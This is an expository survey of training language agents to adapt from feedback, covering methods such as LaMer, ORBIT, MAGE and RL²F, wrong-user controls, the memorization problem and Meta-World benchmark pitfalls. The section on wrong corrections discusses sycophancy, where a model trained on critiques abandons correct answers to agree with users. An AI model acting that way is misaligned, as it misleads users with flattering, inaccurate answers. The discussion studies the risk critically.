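| What adapts | Feedback per task or user | Cost per task or user | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
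| A whole reward model (Hejna and Sadigh) | 36 to 2,500 comparisons | Repeated gradient steps, plus training a policy | New tasks for the same robot |
| Mixing weights (MRM) | About three conversations, or 50 comparisons | One gradient step and two stored numbers | Blends of the shared reward functions |
| The prompt (FSPO) | Eight comparisons | No training, but a longer prompt | Users similar to those in training |
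| Temporary weights (Wang and colleagues) | A few comparisons | One pass through the network | Tastes that the model's existing representations can separate |
| A separate adapter | More than a few comparisons, to avoid overfitting | Backpropagation and a stored module | Widest in principle |

For a chatbot with many users who each give little feedback, adapters are the hardest to justify. Mixing weights require few resources but have brought only a small gain on real choices. Prompts are the easiest to try, since the user's comparisons can go directly into an existing model, and deleting the comparisons undoes the adaptation. When a robot must learn a new skill, however, neither a prompt nor a pair of mixing weights can supply a reward for behaviour that the shared model has never learned to score.

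The first thing to build is a good pooled model. A pooled model came within a point of MRM on PRISM, and unpersonalized tuning did as well on Roleplay as FSPO with four comparisons. If a personalized system can't beat the pooled model on new users, those users gain nothing from giving feedback.

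## Training language agents to learn from attempts and corrections

A language agent is a language model that reads a description of its situation, writes its next action and then reads the result. It can learn about a new task by failing and trying again, or from a person who tells it in a sentence what went wrong. Standard training does little to teach a model to learn in either way.

### What training on single attempts leaves out

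Developers usually train language agents with reinforcement learning that rewards success in one attempt. Suppose one search phrase finds the right product for 60% of an online shop's requests, a second phrase works for the other 40%, and the agent can't tell in advance which kind of request it has. Training on single attempts pushes it towards always using the first phrase. Its reward never depends on what it would do after a failure, so training doesn't teach it to switch. Given three attempts, it still succeeds on 60% of requests, while an agent that switched phrases would succeed on all of them by the second attempt.

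Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, found much the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, to play MineSweeper. After training with GiGPO, the best ordinary RL method, the agent solved 52.0% of boards on the first attempt and 55.1% within three. If each attempt had an independent 52% chance of success, three attempts would solve 89%. Part of the shortfall arises because some boards are harder than others, but the agent's sequences of moves also varied much less after RL than before. Variety alone was of little use, though, since the untrained model solved only 8.6% of boards in three attempts.

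### LaMer: credit for a useful failure

Jiang and colleagues propose LaMer (LLM Agent with Meta-RL), which trains the agent on trials of up to three linked episodes.

1. The agent attempts the task. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. It starts again from the same initial state, with the earlier attempts and reflections in its prompt.

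The weights stay fixed during a trial, so this is in-context adaptation, as in RL², except that part of the memory is text a person can read. In the outer loop, an action at step $t$ of episode $n$ gets the return

$$G_t^{(n)}=g_t^{(n)}+\sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1}\gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\,g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the return from the rest of that episode, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole return of a later episode, $N$ is 3 and the discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ is 0.6. Success earns a reward of 10 and failure earns 0.

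Suppose the agent opens a cell with a mine and loses. It records the mine's location in its reflection and succeeds on its second attempt. Ignoring discounting within an episode, the actions in the failed attempt get a return of $0+0.6\times10=6$. If the agent had needed a third attempt to succeed, the return for those actions would have been 3.6.

Whether training makes those actions more likely depends on how other attempts at the same board turned out. For example, if one of four trials succeeds on the first attempt, one on the second and two not at all, the returns for their first attempts are 10, 6, 0 and 0, which average 4. The failed attempt that was followed by a success is 2 above average, so training reinforces it. Ordinary RL would score the same four attempts 10, 0, 0 and 0, which puts that failure 2.5 below average, so training would discourage it. The reflection is also trained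 on the reward from the following episode, so a note that leads to a win becomes more likely.

The discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ determines how much immediate reward the agent should give up to learn something useful for later attempts. Suppose two attempts remain and success earns a reward of 10. A direct approach succeeds 40% of the time, and if it fails once it will fail again. An exploratory attempt never succeeds but gives the next attempt a 90% chance. The direct approach has an expected return of 4 and exploring has an expected return of $9\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, so exploring is better only if the discount is above 0.44. In the experiments, a discount of 0.6 worked best on two of the three main tasks, while 0.9 worked better on MineSweeper.

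### What LaMer gained

Besides MineSweeper, the main tests were Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and Webshop, a simulated shop where the agent must buy a product that fits a description. For each update, ordinary RL used 24 separate attempts per task and LaMer used eight trials of up to three attempts each, so both had the same maximum number of attempts. The table shows the share of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

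| Task | Training | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

After three attempts, LaMer leads by 12, 19 and 14 percentage points. (The paper's abstract swaps the last two figures.) On the first attempt, it trails by 8 points on MineSweeper and 6 on Webshop. This trade-off is worthwhile when the agent can easily retry, but not for a user who will only look at the first answer.

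Part of LaMer's lead comes from its memory, because the RL agents in the table could not see their earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave them the same memory, their three-attempt scores became 47.9%, 60.4% and 74.0%. LaMer still led by 8, 14 and 15 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the training adds. An untrained Qwen3-4B that wrote reflections succeeded at most about 12% of the time on each of the three tasks, so reflection without training was nearly useless at this model size.

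The reflections mattered more than the record of the attempts. With only reflections in memory, LaMer scored 56.4%, 80.5% and 92.8%, better than with both reflections and full attempts. With only the attempts, its Sokoban score fell to 34.8%. A short note about the mistake seems to be easier for a small model to use than a long transcript.

LaMer still beat ordinary RL on harder versions of the games, by about 10 points on Sokoban with the most boxes tested and 5 on MineSweeper with the most mines. To test LaMer on unseen tasks, Jiang and colleagues used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained on four kinds of chore, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, and tested on two others. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for ordinary RL, and on 50.2% of those that involved moving two objects, compared with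 36.0%. The test chores were close to the training ones. For example, cooling an object differs from heating it mainly in which appliance to use.

LaMer also beat GiGPO when both trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Within three attempts, the model trained with LaMer solved 65.6% of MineSweeper boards, compared with 42.2% for the model trained with GiGPO. LaMer's main drawback is that training took about twice as long, because the episodes of a trial have to run one after another.

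### ORBIT: games absent from training

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* tests whether a model trained to learn from its failures still does so in a different game. Its method, ORBIT, is simpler than LaMer because it has no separate reflection step and keeps the whole transcript of earlier episodes in the model's context. Each trial has three episodes, and the reward is the number of successful episodes, which corresponds to $K=0$ with no discount.

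The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a fixed bias. The test games were a maze in which the agent sees only the neighbouring cells, and Mastermind with a hidden code of three different digits from 1 to 6. Mastermind has 120 possible codes and allows three guesses per episode, so the agent has to carry information from one episode to the next. The table shows Qwen3-8B's success in the third episode.

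| Game | Untrained | Single-episode RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The maze result is better evidence of a general skill than LaMer's result on household chores, because the maze is unlike any of the training games. Mastermind is closer to the training games because, as in Wordle, the player deduces a hidden sequence from feedback on each guess. Even so, single-episode RL made the model worse at Mastermind. ORBIT's 59% is well short of ideal, since a perfect player would know the code after the six guesses in the first two episodes.

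After failing the first maze episode, the untrained model visited an average of 1.6 new cells in the second. Single-episode RL raised this to 4.1 and ORBIT to 4.7, so by this measure single-episode RL already produced most of the extra exploration. ORBIT's larger advantage on Mastermind therefore probably comes from making better use of the feedback on earlier guesses.

Larger models gained more. Increasing the model size from 4 to 8 to 14 billion parameters raised success mostly in the third episode and hardly at all in the first. The 14-billion version matched GPT-5.2, a far stronger general model, on average across the two games. But the researchers picked its best checkpoint by third-episode success on these same games, which favours it somewhat.

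### MAGE: adapting to an opponent

In a game against another player, an agent has to learn how that player behaves. *MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three-episode trials, each against a single opponent drawn from a varied group. In Tic-Tac-Toe, the group included players that search ahead, players with favourite patterns and players that move at random. In Kuhn Poker, a three-card game, it included cautious, aggressive and intermediate players. The agent isn't told which kind it faces and has to work it out from its reflections on earlier games.

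MAGE rewards each episode by the change in score from the previous episode, $R(\tau_n)-R(\tau_{n-1})$. If a win scores 10 and a loss scores −10, a trial of two losses and then a win gives rewards of −10, 0 and 20, for a total of 10. Three wins give 10, 0 and 0, which is also 10. The intermediate scores cancel, so only the last episode's score affects the total, and the agent can explore in the first two without lowering it. In the experiments, rewards are discounted by 0.6 between episodes, so the first result still has some influence.

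The second change is that MAGE judges each result by comparing it only with others against the same opponent, because beating a random player is weak evidence of skill. When Yang and colleagues compared results across different opponents instead, success at Tic-Tac-Toe fell from 67.2% to 54.7%. With human feedback, it would make sense to compare results only with others rated by the same user, since some users are pleased with nearly everything.

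| Task | GiGPO | LaMer | MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 41.4% | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| Kuhn Poker | 65.6% | 59.4% | 65.6% |
| ALFWorld | 88.3% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Sokoban | 71.9% | 68.8% | 77.3% |
| Webshop | 79.7% | 70.3% | 100% |

Tic-Tac-Toe gives the clearest evidence of adapting to an opponent. Against a stronger search program than any in training, where a win is nearly impossible, MAGE's draw rate rose from 81.2% to 100% over the trial. But the study's main measure counts a task as solved if the agent has succeeded at least once so far, so it can't fall with more attempts and can rise even if the agent learns nothing. Kuhn Poker gives almost no evidence of adaptation, because ordinary RL also reached the maximum score and an untrained model scored 64.8%.

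In the table, LaMer did worse than ordinary RL on both Sokoban and Webshop, although it did much better on both in its own study. The two studies used the same base model, but MAGE's experiments let the model reason at length before acting and added penalties for losses, invalid moves and long answers. Training across attempts therefore seems to help less reliably than either study suggests by itself, and its benefit depends on details of the reward. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of training to agents that search for information, with a written reflection after each episode.

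### Lessons for the next task

A LaMer agent retries the same puzzle, and so does ORBIT in its test games. But users seldom make the same request repeatedly. They want a correction to today's email to improve tomorrow's, so the agent has to work out which part of the correction applies to the new email.

In *LatentGym*, Mittal, Castellani and colleagues (2026) built sequences of ten related games that share a hidden pattern. In one sequence, the agent must find a secret number between 1 and 1,000 in each game, and is told after each guess whether the number is higher or lower. The secret is always 592, 781 or 926, but the agent doesn't know this at first. Halving the range takes up to ten guesses, while an agent that has learned the three numbers needs at most three.

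They then trained Qwen3-8B in two ways. Single-task RL rewarded each game separately, and cross-task RL rewarded the total over all ten. In number guessing, the untrained model earned a total of 2.2, single-task RL 3.4 and cross-task RL 5.8. With hidden patterns absent from training, cross-task RL still beat single-task RL by 26% on average across six games. On entirely new games it beat the untrained model by 14%, but this test did not include single-task RL, so some of the gain may come from playing games better in general.

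Mittal and colleagues also tested gathering evidence separately from using it. One model played the first few games, and another took over with the full transcript. Using the cross-task model for the later games raised the reward in those games by 13–30%, while using it for the earlier games raised that same reward by 1–17%. In number guessing, most of the benefit therefore came from using evidence that either model would have collected, much as ORBIT's maze results suggested. Surprisingly, models trained with only a success or failure signal after each game performed better under varied test conditions than models that were also shown the right answer.

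Another approach trains one model to write lessons for another. In Shalev, Ding and Jamnik's *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), a "reflector" reads an agent's past attempts and writes instructions for tasks the agent hasn't seen. The reflector is trained with RL and rewarded when its instructions help. Trained reflectors did better than an untrained one on most held-out task families.

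### Learning from an informed teacher

A correction can identify what went wrong in an attempt, which the failure alone often doesn't show. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) train models at Google DeepMind to make better use of such feedback. Their method, RL²F, turns an ordinary problem with a known answer into a dialogue.

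1. A student model answers, and an automatic checker marks the answer.
2. If it is wrong, a teacher model comments on the mistake. The teacher has the reference solution, or the results of hidden tests for a programming problem, and must not give the answer away.
3. The student tries again with the whole conversation in its context.
4. The student earns 1 if it gets the answer right before the turns run out, and 0 otherwise. RL then updates its weights.

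The teacher has the solution in its prompt, so it can be a copy of the student. This makes the dialogues cheap to produce. The teacher appears to leak the solution only rarely. When Klissarov and colleagues checked its comments in tests of existing models, it had revealed the solution in 0.3% of cases.

They first trained Gemma 3 12B on competition mathematics. Ordinary RL on single answers improved the first answer just as much as RL²F did, but RL²F's advantage grew with each round of comments. They then trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on harder mathematics. With a teacher's comments, it nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test. The table shows how training only on mathematics changed Flash's scores on other tests.

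| Test | Teacher comments? | Before | Single-answer RL | RL²F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) | Yes | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Codeforces (programming) | Yes | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguini (linguistic puzzles) | Yes | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Maze navigation | No | 75.0 | 78.4 | 87.5 |
| Only Connect Wall | No | 53.0 | 44.8 | 72.0 |
| Aider (code editing) | No | 21.3 | 12.2 | 18.7 |
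| Eliciting user preferences | No | 29.3 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Movie recommendations | No | 69.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |

The training transferred to other tasks, but unevenly. Linguini accounts for two-thirds of the total gain on the three tests with a teacher. On the ten tests without a teacher, five of which are in the table, the average gain was about 5 points. The two tests closest to personalization improved by 3.2 and 0.3 points, so learning to accept corrections in mathematics helped little with learning a person's tastes.

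Klissarov and colleagues think the training makes models more likely to revise their answers when corrected. In their examples, the original Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated the same wrong answer after getting precise comments on its errors, while the trained version revised its assumptions and solved the problem. They chose these examples to illustrate the difference, so the examples don't show how common it is.

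In another version, the student also learns to predict the teacher's comments without seeing the solution, so it practices finding mistakes from the attempt alone. At test time, the model comments on its own answers and revises them. Its self-correction improved enough to outperform a model that received comments from a teacher who knew the answer. Predicting the critique works in mathematics because a careful reader can find the error in the attempt. But a model can't predict that a user will object to bullet points until it knows something about the user, because the response doesn't reveal that preference.

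### Whether larger models have the same gap

Most of this training used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those in commercial agents. Larger models use feedback better. In tests by Klissarov and colleagues, GPT-5 improved more over several rounds of comments than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generally did better than the smaller Gemini models. All of them still failed many problems despite repeated help from a teacher that had the solution. *Feedback Friction* (2025) also found that large models, including Claude 3.7, failed to fully incorporate outside feedback, and that changing how answers were sampled helped only modestly.

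Mittal and colleagues found related problems when they gave their games to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the number game, all three kept guessing the middle of the range first, long after the same few numbers had come up repeatedly. Nobody had told them to look for a pattern, so solving each game separately was a defensible reading of the instructions. Gemini's play was harder to defend in a variant where the secrets always fell in a narrow band, because it noted this in its reasoning and still guessed the middle of the full range.

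The *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tests current agents on realistic office work, in 120 sequences of five linked assignments. In one setting, the agent submits each assignment once and gets no comments. In a second setting, a failed submission gets a comment naming the kind of fault, and the agent may revise once. The second setting raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 points across 17 combinations of model and software. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7%. The exam is strict, because an agent fails an assignment if it misses one of about 27 criteria, and then forfeits the rest of the sequence. Some of the 5.3-point gain may also come from having a second try rather than from the comment. Still, strong agents evidently fail to use much of the available feedback.

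Storing feedback well can provide some of the benefit of meta-training without the training. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 attempted 97 tasks four times with fixed weights. The number of tasks it solved rose from 26 in the first round to 48 in the fourth when it had stored instruction from earlier attempts, but its results stayed flat without it. For builders with access to a model this strong, it makes sense to try saving corrections and adding them to the prompt before training on linked attempts.

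### When the correction is wrong

RL²F's teacher comments only after the checker has rejected an answer, so during training a comment always means that the student was wrong, and the student never has to defend a correct answer. Real users sometimes object to correct answers. Suppose a model's answers are right 90% of the time, and a user objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. After an objection, the chance that the answer was wrong is $0.08/(0.08+0.09)$, or 47%. A model that had learned to give way every time would abandon a correct answer after more than half of the objections.

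Klissarov and colleagues ask whether their training could encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the same warning about models trained on written critiques in general. For problems with checkable answers, an obvious remedy is to include mistaken objections in the dialogues and reward the student for keeping a correct answer. This is harder to apply to matters of taste. A user who says a reply is too formal is right by definition, but a user who says it contains an error may be wrong. A useful assistant has to treat these two kinds of correction differently, and training on mathematics covers only claims of error.

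### Corrections without an answer key

LaMer, ORBIT and MAGE depend on a rule for judging whether an attempt succeeded, and RL²F depends on a known solution. But when a user asks for a warmer tone, no program can check whether the revision is warm enough for them.

Early attempts to train on users' comments were discouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) collected negative comments from real conversations and had a strong model use them to rewrite the replies. The rewrites were not necessarily better than fresh replies the same model wrote without the comments. Training on the feedback helped on one benchmark but not on a harder one.

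Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the scoring is largely at fault. They compared revisions made with and without the user's comment, partly on synthetic problems where the right fix was known. Revisions that used the comment fixed the problem significantly more often. But when only the comment made a fix possible, language models acting as judges often preferred the reply without the fix. A developer who trains an agent with such a judge in place of RL²F's checker could end up rewarding it for ignoring what the user said.

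Another option is to keep asking people for feedback, but less often. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) uses written comments from experts to build a stand-in for their judgement. Ye and Benton train a model against the stand-in until the model starts to exploit the stand-in's errors, then collect fresh comments and update the stand-in. With Qwen3-8B and creative writing, putting the comments in the stand-in's prompt recovered up to 35% of the performance of full expert supervision with a fiftieth of the expert samples. Fine-tuning the stand-in recovered 80% with as little as a twentieth. These results are for training one model for everybody, and a single user supplies far fewer comments than a group of paid experts.

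Simulated users could supply the missing answer key. FSPO's synthetic personas already have written descriptions. A teacher given one of these could object to a reply without revealing the description, just as RL²F's teacher gives feedback without revealing the solution. The reward should depend on how well the agent handles the simulated user's next, different request, so that the agent learns about the user from the correction and doesn't just fix one reply. Some objections should be careless or contradict earlier ones. The agent would still be learning from a language model's imitation of how people complain, so it would need testing with real people.

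## Testing whether adaptation happened

A model that does better after reading a user's data may not have learned anything about that user. Suppose a personalized model correctly predicts 60% of new users' choices with no data from them, and 70% when its prompt contains ten of the user's past choices. If it still scores 68% when the prompt contains ten choices made by somebody else, only 2 points of the 10-point gain depend on whose choices the model sees.

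Eight of the ten points are a general improvement, because the model still reaches 68% in the wrong-user control, where it is given another user's choices. The model can learn from anyone's choices what kind of question to expect and which replies most people like. Only the last two points, from 68% to 70%, depend on whose choices they are. Without the control, all ten points could be mistaken for personalization.

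The 60% baseline may also be too low. A model that always had examples in its prompt during training may do badly with an empty prompt, so a pooled model trained without anyone's history is a fairer baseline. If that model scores 69%, giving feedback improves users' results by only one point.

The score with a stranger's data should be compared with the no-data score, because a stranger's data can do harm. Suppose a model scores 60% with no data, 52% with a stranger's data and 61% with the user's own. The nine-point gap between the last two shows that the model clearly uses the history, but the user hardly benefits, gaining only one point over no data. The choice of stranger also matters, since two people who both like short replies can swap histories without lowering the score. It is safer to average over several strangers, each with the same number of examples, and to look separately at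 questions on which users disagree. For a robot, the equivalent control is to supply the rewards or demonstrations from another task.

### A test procedure

1. Split the tasks or users three ways. Training tasks fit the weights, validation tasks choose the settings and the checkpoint, and test tasks give the final score once. Hoppmann and Scholz set out this split formally. Each test task then needs its own split into a support set and a held-out set.

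2. Fix the adaptation budget in advance and count everything in it, including practice episodes, skipped questions and gradient steps. Every method in the comparison gets the same budget.

3. Plot performance against the number of shots, starting at zero. A curve that starts high and stays flat shows a good general model. A curve that starts low and rises is a sign of adaptation, although the example above shows that part of the rise can be general as well.

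4. Run the simple alternatives: the model without adaptation, a pooled model with plain fine-tuning on the same examples, and a model that retrieves the user's most relevant past examples and puts them in the prompt. Add the wrong-user control.

5. Report results for each task, or for the worst-served tenth of users, beside the average. Use separate test data to pick out the badly served users and to score them, or chance will exaggerate the problem.

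It also helps to define exactly what the score measures. Hoppmann and Scholz complain that papers often illustrate their performance measures in figures and captions but rarely define them mathematically, which makes fair comparison harder.

### When the input gives the task away

A model can finish meta-training without learning to use the support set. Suppose one training user asks only about cooking and always picks the shorter reply, while another asks only about programming and always picks the longer one. The rule "short for cooking, long for programming" predicts every choice correctly, so nothing in training rewards the model for using the past choices in the support set. If the model learns this rule, it will get every prediction wrong for a third user who asks about cooking and prefers long replies, even when the support set contains five of that user's choices.

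Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, call this the memorization problem. In its complete form,

$$I(\hat y^*;\mathcal D\mid x^*,\theta)=0,$$

where $\hat y^*$ is the prediction, $\mathcal D$ the support set, $x^*$ the new input and $\theta$ the trained weights. The formula means that once the input and the weights are given, the support set makes no difference to the prediction. This isn't ordinary overfitting, because the model can do well on new questions from its training users. It fails only on new users.

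A meta-learner may not learn to adapt if one fixed model could solve all its training tasks. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests prescriptions, where each patient is a task and the medical history is the support set. The system could learn to recognise its training patients and ignore their histories. For a new patient, it would be no better than a model trained on pooled patient data.

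They also built a test of the problem from pictures of objects. The model had to estimate how far each object was turned from its own reference position. With only 50 training objects, a network can recognize each one and memorize its reference position, but for a new object, only the support set contains that information. Networks that memorized had lower training error than networks that learned to adapt, so choosing the model with the best training score would select one that had memorized.

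A model may not have learned to adapt if it has high accuracy on training tasks before any adaptation but low accuracy on new tasks after adaptation.

In image classification, a designer can **shuffle the labels**, renumbering the classes at random in every task so that only the support set shows which number means "cat". For the cooking example, the designer could add a copy of each user with every choice reversed, in both the support set and the held-out set. The topic then no longer predicts the answer. This is suitable for matters of taste, but reversing choices on every topic would also teach the model that half of all users prefer wrong answers.

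**Hiding details that identify the task**, such as names, account numbers or goal coordinates, removes the shortcut, though it may also remove something the model needs. In the cooking example, the topic is part of the question, so it can't be hidden.

Yin and colleagues add noise to the weights that don't adapt and penalize precision in those weights with $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I))$. Memorizing every training task requires precise weights and so increases the penalty, whereas reading the support set does not. If $\beta$ is too small, the model still memorizes, and if it is too large, the model can't store enough to do the task.

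Yin and colleagues also tested the penalty on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters, after deliberately fixing each character's label across tasks. With 20 possible labels and one example of each, the penalty raised MAML's score from 7.8%, barely above the 5% expected from guessing, to 83.3%. On harder photographs with five labels, it raised the score from 26.3% to 43.6%, but a nearest-neighbour baseline from earlier work had already reached 41.1%. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all the weights, helped much less on the rotated objects. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) takes a related approach, adding a term to the objective that encourages the model to use the support set.

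### Meta-World

Meta-World is the standard test of whether a robot policy can learn a new kind of task. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built it because earlier studies mostly varied only one quantity between tasks, such as a simulated robot's running direction. It has 50 families of tasks for one simulated arm, including opening a door, pushing a puck and closing a drawer. Within a family, each arrangement of object and goal is a separate task. An attempt typically counts as a success if the object ends up within a few centimetres of its goal.

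| Test | Training | Testing | Is the goal visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML1 | 50 arrangements in one family | 50 new arrangements in the same family | No |
| ML10 | 10 families, with varied arrangements | 5 new families | Depends on the study |
| ML45 | 45 families, with varied arrangements | 5 new families | Depends on the study |

The agent never receives a task label. In ML1, it has already trained on this type of task and must find the hidden goal by trial and error. In ML10 and ML45, it faces types of task it has never trained on, although Yu and colleagues chose training tasks that resemble the test tasks.

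Varying the objects' positions guards against memorization. If the door always stood in one place and the drawer in another, the agent could identify the task from position alone. Yu and colleagues warn that camera images could bring the problem back, because an agent that sees a door can tell which task it has been given.

Studies disagree about whether the agent is shown the goal in ML10 and ML45, the two larger tests. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) state in *Meta-World+* that meta-RL agents get zeros in place of the goal's coordinates. Najar and colleagues hide the goal in ML1 but show it in ML10 and ML45, and describe this as the usual convention. In their version, the arrangement can also change between episodes of a trial, so mainly the kind of job carries over from one episode to the next. The software offers a goal-hidden and a goal-observable version of each environment,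 according to the *Basic Usage* page of the Farama Foundation's official documentation. If a paper reports an ML10 score without naming the version, readers can't tell how much the agent had to discover.

### A benchmark that changed without notice

At some point after Meta-World's release, new reward functions replaced the original ones, with no clear record of the change. The old reward for picking up and placing an object could reach about 1,200 per step, while the new rewards stay between 0 and 10 in every task family. Papers kept comparing scores across the two versions.

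McLean and colleagues reran several methods on both. The table shows success on MT10, a set of ten families for multi-task agents, which do get a task label. The published scores all come from a comparison in one earlier paper.

| Method | Published | Old rewards | New rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

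When all three methods are tested on the same rewards, Soft Modularization scores highest on both the old and new versions, though its lead on the new rewards is under two points. The published comparison placed it last, 17 points behind MOORE, because it used Soft Modularization's score on the old rewards and the other two methods' scores on the new ones. The apparent progress from one method to the next was largely due to this change in rewards.

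The effect was smaller for meta-RL but still changed how MAML and RL² ranked. MAML did about equally well on both versions. RL² matched MAML on the new rewards but fell well behind on the old ones, probably because it takes the raw reward as an input and the old rewards varied widely in size. A researcher who tested only on the old version would conclude that adapting by gradient steps works better than adapting through memory.

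McLean and colleagues' release keeps both sets of rewards as named options. They advise authors to state the version and to run the baselines themselves instead of copying numbers. In their tests, they give each agent ten episodes to adapt and then score it on three more, over ten random seeds. They also added an intermediate set of 25 training families, which takes about half as much compute as the largest set. MAML did about equally well on new families regardless of how many it had trained on, so more variety in training does not by itself improve every method.

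### Current scores, and what the averages hide

Among agents that learn from rewards, Najar and colleagues' METTA has the best recent success rate on the unseen families. Other strong scores from 2026 come from agents that learn from demonstrations, which is a different problem.

| Study | What the agent gets on a new family | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Najar and colleagues | Rewards and a visible goal, over up to 25 episodes | Over 50% | Over 50% |
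| *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation* | A few demonstrations, with fine-tuning | 56.8% | 37.5% |
| *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* | A demonstration, with fixed weights | Not reported here | 41.3% |

On ML45, *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026) only tied with its strongest baseline. *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor* (2026) reached its 41.3% success rate with demonstrations recorded in exactly the arrangement the agent then faced. With a demonstration from a different arrangement of the same job, success fell to 34.0%. The comparison is much like a wrong-user control, and it suggests that most of the score came from learning what the job was and a smaller part from copying the particular movements. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test had only 30 episodes per family and one training run.

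An average over five families can also mislead, because solving one more family completely adds 20 points. In *Keep the Effect, Drop the Actor*, success ranged from 73.3% on one family to 3.3% on another. Atamuradov's MAML agent averaged 13.2% on ML10, with 42% for closing a door, 20% for sweeping an object into place, 4% for opening a drawer and 0% for the other two. Door-opening and sweeping were both among the training families, so the agent was mostly reusing familiar movements.

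The best method also varies by task family. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (2025) ranked seven methods throughout training on ML10, with 1 as the best rank. Its own method, GLiBRL, had an average rank of 1.5 on closing a door and 4.4 on sweeping, while ECET averaged 4.4 on closing a door and 1.4 on sweeping. MAML, published eight years earlier, had the best average rank over all five families. All seven methods were nearly tied on placing an object on a shelf, most likely because nearly all of them failed.

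The choice of checkpoint also distorts scores. Yu and colleagues' original scores, such as 31.6% for MAML on ML10, average the highest success rates reached at any point in training. This uses the test tasks to choose when to stop, which should be done with validation tasks. Atamuradov's 13.2% is the score at the end of training, so part of the difference may come from the choice of checkpoint.

### MUSE: a prompt that did not learn to adapt

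Few personalization studies have run the controls needed to separate learning about a user from general improvement. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026) ran several of these controls on their own method, MUSE, and reported in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* that MUSE failed.

MUSE keeps the language model's weights fixed and improves a single instruction that all users share. The instruction tells the model how to turn a user's history into a short description, with a summary, a few examples and a few rules. The model then answers the user's next question with that description in its prompt. The outer loop works by rewriting:

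1. Build descriptions for a few training users with the current instruction, and score the answers to other questions from the same users.
2. Show the model its mistakes and ask for a better general instruction.
3. Keep the rewrite if the score is no worse, and measure it on the validation users.
4. At the end, freeze the instruction with the best validation score and use it for the test users.

Byrne and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, and two benchmarks. In LaMP-2 the model predicts which of 15 categories a user would give a news article. In LaMP-3 it predicts how many stars, from one to five, a user would give a product. Each benchmark had 40 training users, 30 validation users and 200 test users, with no overlap between the groups, and each test user had one test question.

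| What the model gets | LaMP-2 accuracy | LaMP-3 average error, in stars |
|---|---|---|
| No user data | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| A description of a random other user | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| A description from a standard hand-written instruction | 74.5% | 0.450 |
| A description from MUSE's starting instruction | 77.5% | 0.400 |
| A description from MUSE's evolved instruction | 76.5% | 0.425 |
| The same, but evolved on swapped histories | 74.0% | 0.425 |
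| The user's 5 most relevant past items | 76.5% | 0.285 |
| The user's 20 most relevant past items | 79.0% | 0.250 |

Evolution did not improve on the starting instruction, which scored slightly higher than the evolved one on both benchmarks, although neither difference was significant (p = 0.85 and 0.52). The next control swapped the histories during evolution, so that the model described one training user and then answered another's questions. This should have kept evolution from improving how the instruction adapts to people. Yet when tested with users' own histories, the resulting instruction did about as well as the one evolved with matched histories (p = 0.44 and 1.00).

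Simple retrieval was the strongest method. On product ratings, pasting 20 past reviews into the prompt cut the error from 0.425 to 0.250 stars (p < 0.001) and took one model call instead of two. The raw ratings preserve how strictly a person rates, which a short description probably loses. On news categories, retrieval's small lead was not statistically significant.

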